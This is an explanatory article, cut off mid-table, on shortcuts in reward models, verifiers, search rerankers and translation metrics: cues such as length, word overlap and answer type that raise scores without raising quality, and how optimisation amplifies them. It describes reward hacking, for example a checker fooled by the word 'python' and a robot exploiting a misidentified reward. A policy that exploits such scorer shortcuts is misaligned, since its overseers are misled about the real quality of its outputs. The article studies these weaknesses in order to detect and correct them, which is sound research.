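# Shortcuts in reward models and other learned rerankers, and how optimisation amplifies them

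## What is a learned scorer, and when is a cue it uses a shortcut?

A learned scorer is a trained model that gives a candidate output a number, or a verdict such as "correct", so that a system can rank candidates and keep the best one. Search engines, chatbots and systems that solve mathematics problems use such scorers because a machine can produce candidate answers far more easily than a person can check them. The *policy* is the model that generates the candidates. The *true reward* is the quality people want, such as correctness or a careful human's judgement, and the *proxy score* is the scorer's numerical stand-in for it. A *shortcut* is a feature, such as length or a confident tone, that raises the proxy score because it correlated with quality in the training data, even though changing it alone does not change quality.

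### From one prompt to one answer

Take a problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people; how many does each person eat? A language model writes by sampling one fragment of text after another, so the same prompt can yield many different solutions. Some reach the right answer, 6. Another might forget that a dozen is twelve and arrive at half a cookie. A scorer reads the problem together with each solution, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. This procedure is *best-of-N* sampling:

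$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r_\theta(x, y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the $N$ candidates, $r_\theta(x, y_i)$ is the proxy score of candidate $y_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the scorer's adjustable parameters. The operator $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest score, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer the user sees.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and used this rule with $N = 100$. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a scorer to predict the label. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger, which largely explains why developers use scorers.

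Developers can also use the scores to change the policy itself. In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the policy samples a group of $G$ candidates for one prompt, and each candidate receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four candidates score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are roughly +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the training step makes outputs like the first two more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. Raising $N$ and training for more steps both increase the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a system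 selects or trains outputs for a high proxy score.

### Kinds of scorer

A *reward model* is usually a language model trained on human comparisons to give each answer a single score. An *outcome verifier*, like the one Cobbe and colleagues built, estimates whether the final result is right. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of reasoning. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. A *passage reranker* is used in search, where it scores passages retrieved from an index, rather than text written by a policy, for relevance to the query.

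The scorers get their training signal from different sources, but they all lose information about quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss as the compression of many aspects of quality into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. The GSM8K labels, for example, depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 6 through bad reasoning counts as correct.

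### How comparisons become a score

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every answer has an underlying score and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, write it in the usual notation:

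$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) for prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: a score difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

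$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 on one question and 5 on another are weak evidence of which answer is better. Best-of-N also compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant measure of a cue is its *within-prompt correlation* with the score, the correlation among candidates for one prompt.

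### Why the data leave room for shortcuts

The following four comparisons are invented. In each, the annotator chose the correct answer, which was also 40 words longer.

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80 | 12 (correct, 60 words) | 15 (wrong, 20 words) |
| 7 × 8 | 56 (correct, 60 words) | 54 (wrong, 20 words) |
| Half of 130 | 65 (correct, 60 words) | 60 (wrong, 20 words) |
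| 9 squared | 81 (correct, 60 words) | 18 (wrong, 20 words) |

Suppose the scorer adds $a$ points for a correct answer and $b$ points for every 40 words. The score difference in every row is then $a + b$. The loss depends on that sum alone, and the data contain no information on how to split it. Three scorers that fit the comparisons equally well behave quite differently on a pair in which the *wrong* answer is the longer one:

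| Points for correctness and length | Loss on the data | Chance given to the correct answer, rival 40 words longer | Same, rival 80 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=4,\ b=0$ | 0.018 | 98% | 98% |
| $a=2,\ b=2$ | 0.018 | 50% | 12% |
| $a=0,\ b=4$ | 0.018 | 2% | 0.03% |

Ordinary gradient training that starts from $a = b = 0$ produces the scorer in the middle row, because both weights get the same update at every step. That scorer ranks all four training pairs correctly, and it would also correctly rank any new pairs of the same kind.

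Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robots. They trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks and reached 93 to 98 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons. For a robot that feeds a patient, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward function relied on the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, instead of the distance. A robot trained on that reward carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60 percent of trials, against 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward still scored it more than twice as high as the other robot.

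Real preference data are less lopsided than the invented table. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time; for technical jargon the figure was 54.4 percent. The skew towards longer answers varies a good deal between datasets. In Anthropic's public hh-rlhf data, chosen answers are barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). In another pool of human comparisons, described in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), annotators chose the shorter answer 40.3 percent of the time, so always choosing the longer one would be right in just under 60 percent of pairs at best. *The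 Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports largely similar statistics, including length, for chosen and rejected answers in the Tülu 3 data. *UNMASK* (2026) found the opposite skew in one part of the RewardBench 2 test set, where length and formatting mostly mark the rejected answers.

Length alone predicts human choices poorly in most of these collections, but a scorer may still give it weight if correctness is hard to detect and length is easy. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the policy worked well, and suggested that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

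### Would more comparisons help?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to limited data, which suggests collecting more. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that more data of the same kind will not do. They study direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with an implicit score inside it. They divide the features of an answer into core features, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which do not. With one feature of each sort, and small score differences, their solution for the weight on the spurious feature reduces to

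$$w_s \;\propto\; \Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average leads of chosen over rejected answers in the core and the spurious feature, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the average squared difference in the core feature, and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the two differences. No term in the formula shrinks as the dataset grows. The weight is zero only if the chosen answers' lead in length is exactly what their lead in quality would predict.

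That exact match is less unusual than it sounds. The two terms cancel if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities that depend only on core quality and the data contain enough long bad answers and short good ones. A large dataset then recovers the true weights, as logistic regression does whenever its model is correct. The theorem matters for data that depart from this ideal. Annotators may favour the cue themselves, or the scorer may have no good representation of correctness to put weight on. Collecting more data fixes a shortage of examples but neither of these problems.

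The experiments are consistent with this, although the correlations in them are far stronger than the skews above. The LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that a neural network's accuracy on pairs with reversed cues stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. The researchers also trained a small language model to choose hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the street number, correlated almost perfectly with value for money. The model chose correctly 92 percent of the time while the correlation held, 74 percent when they removed it and 64 percent when they reversed it.

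Ordinary preference data lack the comparison needed to tell these scorers apart. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls two answers a *tie* if they are equal in quality but differ in the cue, and each is equally likely to be labelled the winner. If we add a pair of correct answers to the invented set, one of 20 words and one of 60, and label it once with each answer as the winner, the loss on that pair is lowest at $b = 0$. Of the three scorers in the table, only the first is then still among the best fits.

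### When a cue counts as a shortcut

Many cues carry real information. On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, longer replies tend to collect more upvotes, and *WorldPM* (2025) suggests this is because they usually reflect more effort. In search, a passage that shares no words with the query is often off topic, and a passage without a date cannot answer a question that begins with "when". A correlation between a scorer's output and length, word overlap or answer type is therefore not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

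The test is an intervention: change the cue, hold quality fixed, and see whether the score moves. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express the first half of this as an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

$R$ is the scorer and $X$ is a prompt. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of the same answer, with and without the attribute and otherwise identical. Comparing the average scores of answers that happen to have the attribute with those that lack it can mislead badly. If the negative film reviews in a test set also contain more typos, a scorer that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will appear to favour positive reviews.

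The other half, holding quality fixed, takes more judgement. Padding a solution with repetition leaves its quality the same or lowers it, so a higher score for the padded version exposes a shortcut. Adding a missing step makes the solution both longer and better, so the score should rise. When a cue has some value of its own, the shortcut is the part of the score change that the change in quality does not justify, and measuring it requires a baseline. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human choices on the same edited pairs. The scorers in their study favoured answers rewritten as lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people also liked the lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs.

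Human approval may be the wrong baseline. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in comparisons of clinical advice were systematically longer but no safer. A scorer that learns this preference for length is using a serious shortcut if the true reward is the patient's safety, but not if it is what readers like. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the true reward the developers have in mind, which they have to name before they can test for shortcuts.

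### Shortcuts and random error

Scorers also make mistakes that no cue explains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among outputs with the same true verdict, it is independent of the prompt and the output, and systematic if it depends on their content. A trained network normally gives the same text the same score every time, so "random" is an approximation for a learned scorer. It describes error that doesn't depend on any property a policy could learn to produce.

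For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, Gupta and Joshi write the effect of random error as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the true verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), $\tilde{r}$ is the scorer's verdict, $\rho^+$ is the *false-positive rate*, here the share of all wrong outputs that the scorer accepts, and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and correct ones 0.9. The signal is weaker than it should be, but it still points towards correct answers, and no manner of writing a wrong answer earns more than another.

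A shortcut lets wrong answers score higher. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". If one wrong answer in a thousand contains the word, and the checker is otherwise perfect, its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, and it would probably pass an audit of ordinary outputs. If the policy starts writing the word in every answer, the rate rises to 100 percent, even though the checker hasn't changed.

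## Do rerankers in search, question answering and translation rely on word overlap and answer type?

Rerankers rely on both to some extent, and much more with some sets of candidates than with others. Word overlap is the number of words a candidate shares with the query. Answer type is the kind of thing a question calls for, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". Both cues occur naturally in the data, are easy to compute and usually favour the right candidate, so a reranker is likely to learn them during training.

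### Counting shared words

Answer sentence selection is the task of picking the sentence in a document that answers a question. Bonadiman and Moschitti (2020), in *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection*, tested very crude rules on three datasets. One rule ranks candidates only by how many different words they share with the question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each rule ranked a correct answer first.

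| Rule | WikiQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 14.4 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Most shared words | 32.5 | 65.5 | 23.1 |
| First in the document | 46.1 | 30.5 | 46.1 |
| Most shared words, ties go to the earlier one | 56.4 | 73.1 | 41.0 |

On SQuAD, counting words shared with the question finds the answer 65 percent of the time, without any training. This is in large part because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions after reading a paragraph, so they tended to reuse its words. WikiQA's questions come from Bing search logs, where people type a question before seeing the answer, and there the same method finds the answer only half as often. On Natural Questions, which also consists of real search queries, ranking passages by overlap first and position second does worse than always taking the first passage.

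One WikiQA question is "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?" The correct sentence gives the dates of the first and last broadcasts and calls the show "the series", so it shares only the words "on" and "the" with the question. A sentence about the show's audience ratings shares five words, so a reranker that relied on word overlap would rank it higher.

Developers have often built overlap into their rankers on purpose and tried to make better use of it. *Evidence Aggregation for Answer Re-Ranking in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) discusses a question about which physicist, mathematician and astronomer discovered the first four moons of Jupiter. Passages about Isaac Newton match only the three professions. One passage about Galileo matches the professions and another matches the moons. One of the paper's rerankers joins all the passages that mention a candidate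 and measures how much of the question they cover together, which favours Galileo. This method still matches passages against the question, but makes it much harder for a candidate that fits only part of the question to score well. Combined with a simpler reranker that counts how often each answer appears, this reranker improved on earlier systems by about 8 percentage points on two of three datasets.

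### Matching the type of answer

Answer type doesn't help a model choose between Newton and Galileo, because both are people. But if a passage names only one person, a model can answer a "who" question about it using answer type alone.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, turned this into a rule for sorting test examples. An example is solvable by type matching only if the passage contains exactly one named entity of the answer's type. It is solvable by word matching if the answer lies in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and by position if the answer lies in the first sentence. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on examples that all three shortcuts solve, then tested them on examples that only one shortcut solves.

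The models did best on examples that only the position shortcut solves. They also did better on examples that only word matching or only type matching solves than on examples where all three shortcuts fail, so they had apparently learned a mixture. The researchers then varied the share of training examples on which a shortcut fails. For position, the performance gap between test examples the shortcut solves and those it doesn't disappeared when that share reached 70 percent. For word matching and type matching, the gap remained at almost every share they tried. Some of that gap may not come from a shortcut, because a passage that names five people makes a "who" question harder for any reader.

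These models extract an answer from a passage, and the study did not test rerankers. The closest it came was a multiple-choice test in which a model scores four given options. The models first learned to use overlap between option and passage, but by the end of training they relied more on single words that happened to be associated with correct options.

Type can also be a useful thing to add to a reranker. Jia and Chen (2022), in *A Method of Query Graph Reranking for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, worked on a system that answers questions from Freebase, a large database of facts. The system generates many candidate paths through the database, and each path leads to an answer. Asked where the Galapagos Islands are on a world map, the first-stage ranker chose a path to a book, *The Far Side of the World*. Jia and Chen added a second score for how well the type of the answer fits the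 question:

$$s^* = s' + s''$$

where $s'$ is the match between question and path, and $s''$ is the match between question and answer type. With $s''$, the system picked a path to Galápagos province and the Pacific Ocean.

On the WebQuestions dataset, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 52.4 with the first-stage ranker alone to 56.0 with the full reranker. Answer types account for only part of that gain, since retraining the reranker without them gave 53.9. On harder questions, the score was 38.4 with the first-stage ranker alone, 39.7 with the reranker retrained without types and 42.9 with the full reranker. Jia and Chen also examined 50 questions that the full reranker had corrected, and in 52 percent of them it had replaced an answer of the wrong type.

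Whether answer type is evidence or a shortcut depends mostly on the candidates. If a question asks for a person and many of the wrong candidates are books or award nominations, a type score removes them. If all the candidates are people, it adds about the same amount to each and doesn't change the ranking. It does harm when the right answer has an unexpected type. For example, the answer to "Who won the World Cup in 2010?" is a country, and a reranker that always ranks people first for "who" questions would put a footballer above Spain.

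There is little evidence on whether current reward models rely on answer type. The two studies above used BERT and similar models, which are much smaller than current ones, and neither tested a reward model that scores free-form answers. A large model may well give Spain a high score when it is the correct answer to a "who" question. To find out how much weight such a model gives to type, one would have to compare its scores for wrong answers of the expected type and wrong answers of another type, then check whether the difference is ever large enough to put a wrong answer above a correct one.

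### When the right passage uses different words

The evidence on word overlap is better for modern search. Search systems often fetch some passages with a fast method, then rerank them with a language model. The usual fast method is BM25, which gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. A reranker takes far more computation, which is worthwhile only if it finds relevant passages that a word count misses.

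*Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25. Three were commercial models, one from Cohere and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The OpenAI models received the passages in a prompt and returned them in order. The other three were open models, BGE and two sizes of Jina. They were all tested on 3,759 search queries from Natural Questions, 124 questions about biomedical papers from LitQA2, and 875 fact-checked claims from DRUID, each with about four passages from the web. In DRUID, a passage counts as right if it has enough information to support or refute the claim.

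Their main measure is precision at 1 (P@1), the share of queries for which the top passage is right. They also calculate an alignment value:

$$\Delta P@1 = P@1 - P@1_{\text{BM25}}$$

The second term is the same precision, but with relevance determined by BM25's scores instead of human labels. A negative value means that the reranker matches BM25's word-overlap scores more closely than it matches the human labels. On DRUID, for example, Cohere's reranker has a precision of 0.68 by the human labels and 0.89 by BM25's scores, which gives −0.21.

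| Reranker | P@1, Natural Questions | P@1, LitQA2 | P@1, DRUID | Alignment value, DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | −0.21 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | −0.15 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | −0.20 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | |

On Natural Questions, every reranker beats BM25, and GPT-4o nearly doubles its precision. The GPT-4o models do badly on LitQA2, probably because they had to rank its 145 passages per question a few at a time. On DRUID, the best rerankers beat BM25 by only 7 points, even though BM25 does not do very well there. About half of DRUID's passages are right, so picking at random would give a precision of roughly 0.5. All six alignment values on DRUID are negative.

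To see where the rerankers fail, Hagström and colleagues defined a separation metric for each query:

$$D_S = S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $S$ is any measure of how similar a passage is to the query, in this case BM25. $S_{\text{right}}$ is the highest similarity among the right passages, and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest among the wrong ones. If the metric is negative, some wrong passage is more similar to the query than any right one.

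One query in Natural Questions asks for the real names of the cast of the Indian television series *Tum Hi Ho Bandhu Sakha Tumhi*. The right passage is just a list of actors and their roles, without the show's title. A wrong passage explains how the show got its title and repeats most of it. The researchers report $D_S = -3.68$ for this query, which is the result if BM25 scores the right passage 0 and the wrong one 3.68 ($0 - 3.68 = -3.68$).

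BGE's precision falls sharply when the metric is below −0.5. It drops from 0.85 to 0.31 on Natural Questions, from 0.92 to 0.47 on LitQA2 and from 0.85 to 0.24 on DRUID. These difficult queries make up between a fifth and a third of each dataset. The other rerankers show the same pattern on DRUID:

| Reranker | DRUID, $D_S$ below −0.5 | DRUID, other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.10 | 0.83 |
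| BGE | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Jina turbo | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Jina base | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| BM25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

BM25 scores zero in the first column by construction, because a wrong passage always has the highest BM25 score there. The rerankers find some of the right passages that BM25 misses, but four of the six do worse than the 25 percent expected from picking at random among four passages, one of which is right. A reranker that couldn't tell right passages from wrong ones for these claims should score near 25 percent. Results this far below chance suggest that something about the wrong passages raises their scores.

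It's less clear that rerankers score passages highly because of shared words. Nobody changed the overlap while keeping the meaning fixed, so the evidence is a correlation. Right passages with low overlap are often bare lists or tables, like the cast list, and a reader who doesn't know which page they came from could miss them too. When the researchers put the page title in front of each passage, Cohere's precision on Natural Questions rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and Jina turbo's from 0.56 to 0.69. A title adds both missing context and query words, so this result fits either explanation. DRUID is also an unusually hard test because its creators used Cohere's reranker to select the passages, so even the wrong ones had already scored highly with one reranker.

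The rerankers' results also depend on the query, which by default contained only the claim. One DRUID claim states that WikiLeaks has published a list of people with black money in Swiss banks, and one of the wrong passages does little more than refer to an attached file with such a list. That passage is a reasonable choice if the task is to find text about the claim. Hagström and colleagues rewrote the query as a question about whether the claim is accurate and added the name of the person who made it. GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and its alignment value went from −0.10 to +0.05. GPT-4o mini gained 7 points, BGE 4 and Cohere's reranker only 1. At least for GPT-4o, then, much of the apparent shortcut came from a query that didn't specify what the developers wanted.

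More recent results also suggest that rerankers do more than count matching words. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, had three language models and BM25 rank the same 345 sets of eight news articles, each set about one topic. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with BM25 was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, which means that GPT-5-mini and BM25 put about 70 percent of article pairs in the same order. The share of the query's words found in the top three articles was also 5 to 9 percentage points lower for the models than for BM25.

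This part of Arat and Sefer's study has no relevance labels, so it can't show whether the models were right to depart from BM25. In a second test, on 123 search queries with human labels, precision in the top three passages was 0.74 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.69 for a small dedicated reranker, and the two mostly chose different passages. Arat and Sefer's results are compatible with those of Hagström and colleagues, because a reranker can differ from BM25 on most queries and still go wrong on the minority where a wrong passage repeats the query.

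### Choosing among sampled translations

Machine translation researchers have spent years trying to stop relying on word overlap to score translations. Older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF++, count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference, so they penalise good paraphrases. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, uses the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and its scores match human judgements more closely than BLEU's do.

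Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's blind spots by letting it choose translations. A system that is translating a new sentence has no human reference, so minimum Bayes risk selection uses the system's own samples instead:

1. Sample $N$ translations of the sentence. Amrhein and Sennrich used 100.
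2. Take one of them as the candidate, and treat each of the samples in turn as if it were the reference.
3. Score the candidate against each of these stand-in references and average the scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and return the one with the highest average.

In symbols,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(x, y_i, y_j)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y_i$ is the candidate, $y_j$ is a stand-in reference and $u$ is the metric. It is best-of-N with a proxy score that measures agreement with the other samples. This ought to be a good protection against freak errors. If 90 of 100 samples contain the year 1970, a candidate with 1980 disagrees with 90 references.

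Selection with COMET still let such errors through. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, COMET chose a translation with the year 1980, while chrF++ chose one with the right year. Amrhein and Sennrich checked all the apparent number errors by hand and found that 4.4 percent of the numbers were wrong when BLEU chose the translations, compared with 7.2 percent for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent for the 2021 version. Selection with COMET also led to more errors in names.

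They then measured how much an error lowers the COMET score. In translations into English, changing one digit of a number lowered the average score by 0.024, while changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270, more than ten times as much. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong year therefore affects the score less than an ordinary difference in wording, so a candidate with a wrong year can easily outscore a correct one if it reads slightly better.

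The older metrics did better here because they count overlap, and 1980 doesn't match 1970. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways. If so, the mistake resembles type matching, in that the translation has a year where one belongs, but the wrong year. Adding about 61,000 training examples with corrupted numbers and names, all given lower scores, made COMET more sensitive to these errors but didn't remove the problem.

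These results are now dated, since the study covered one language pair, a fairly weak translation system and metrics from 2020 and 2021. Metrics still have difficulty with names, though. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports that COMET and BLEU both miss mistranslated names between English and Korean, because a name is such a small part of a sentence.

### Do newer metrics choose better translations?

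Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used human raters to test whether selecting translations with neural metrics gives better translations. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them with several neural metrics, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which produces one translation by always taking the most probable next fragment. Other neural metrics scored the selected translations clearly higher than the greedy ones. The human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. When a single metric was used for selection, they generally found no improvement over greedy decoding, and in four cases they found the selected translations significantly worse.

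The selected translations tended to be more fluent in the larger languages, but less accurate in most. In one Chinese example, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two of the metrics selected a fluent English sentence saying that the item is out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found gains because translation systems used to produce clumsy text, which a metric that rewards fluency could fix. Modern systems are already fluent, so reranking now mostly introduces the metric's errors. Ranking the candidates by averaging many metrics did beat greedy decoding, presumably because the metrics don't all make the same mistakes.

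Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, traced the disagreement between metrics to individual sentences. Choosing among 20 English-to-Chinese translations with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. The disagreement was concentrated in about a third of the sentences, where COMET rose and an overlap metric fell. Language-model judges had a similar effect. For example, selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 score and lowered the COMET score.

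A lower BLEU score doesn't prove that a translation is worse, since BLEU also drops when a good translation uses other words than the reference. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found real gains that BLEU missed. They used CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, to choose among up to 1,024 translations. Four bilingual annotators then rated English-to-Japanese output on a scale of 100:

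| Size of the translation model | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Different baselines may explain why this result seems to contradict Kovacs and colleagues. Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with a single random sample, which is usually worse than a greedy translation, and their models were weaker than Gemini. A scorer can weed out poor samples without being good enough to improve on a strong system's first choice. The human test also covered only 50 passages per model.

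For Icelandic, a language the models handle badly, selection made the translations worse. As the number of candidates grew, all the neural metrics kept rising, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The overlap metrics were almost certainly right here, because the samples were often garbled and mixed with words from other languages, such as Chinese, which paraphrasing would not explain.

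In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, who organise the main annual translation contest, warn that automatic scores may favour systems that rerank their own output. They leave the official ranking to human evaluators.

Neural metrics also still rely partly on word overlap. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) looks at translations of social media posts, which are full of slang and cultural references. XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, gave translations with severe errors an average of 0.74 and translations without errors 0.57. Human raters, using their own scale, gave the same two groups 0.29 and 2.33. The paper attributes this to literal translation, which stays close to the words of the original but loses the meaning. This is plausible, but the figures compare groups of translations. Confirming it would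 require human ratings of both a literal and a free translation of each post.

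## What do reward models and verifiers respond to besides quality?

Reward models respond to length, formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, and traces of the language model that wrote the answer. Verifiers that score reasoning step by step are less sensitive to wording, but many give high scores to fluent steps that are wrong. These effects vary widely between scorers, and several newer ones prefer shorter answers instead of longer ones.

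In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on five reward models. The company Skywork built three of them, on the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B (the B stands for billions of parameters). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built another on Llama 3.1 8B. The open-source project OpenAssistant released the oldest in 2023, using DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. Most of the tests use questions with a known answer, so the researchers could change a cue while keeping the answer correct.

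### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times. They kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average) per problem, then had the same model pad the correct one to about 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong solution with each version of the correct one. A reward model that ignores length should do equally well with either version.

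| Reward model | Picks the correct solution, original length | Picks the correct solution, padded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa does no better than chance on the original solutions. Padding the correct solutions raises its accuracy to 84 percent, so it must be responding to length. This scorer would have looked quite good on a test set in which the correct answers happened to be longer.

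The four newer models tend to prefer shorter answers. Padding nearly eliminates the Ai2 model's ability to pick the correct solution. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers curating training data to remove the old preference for long answers. This is plausible, but the newer models differ from DeBERTa in many other ways, and the study doesn't compare models that differ only in curation. Some of the drop may also come from mistakes that the small model sometimes adds when it rewrites a solution to nearly three times its length.

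Padding on this scale is probably rare among the candidates a policy produces on its own. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model, on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval (a collection of open-ended requests), and measured the correlation between length and score within each prompt. The last column of the next table pools all the answers in RewardBench 2 across prompts.

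| Reward model | Within prompt, GSM8K | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Pooled, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.30 | +0.17 | +0.61 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.47 |
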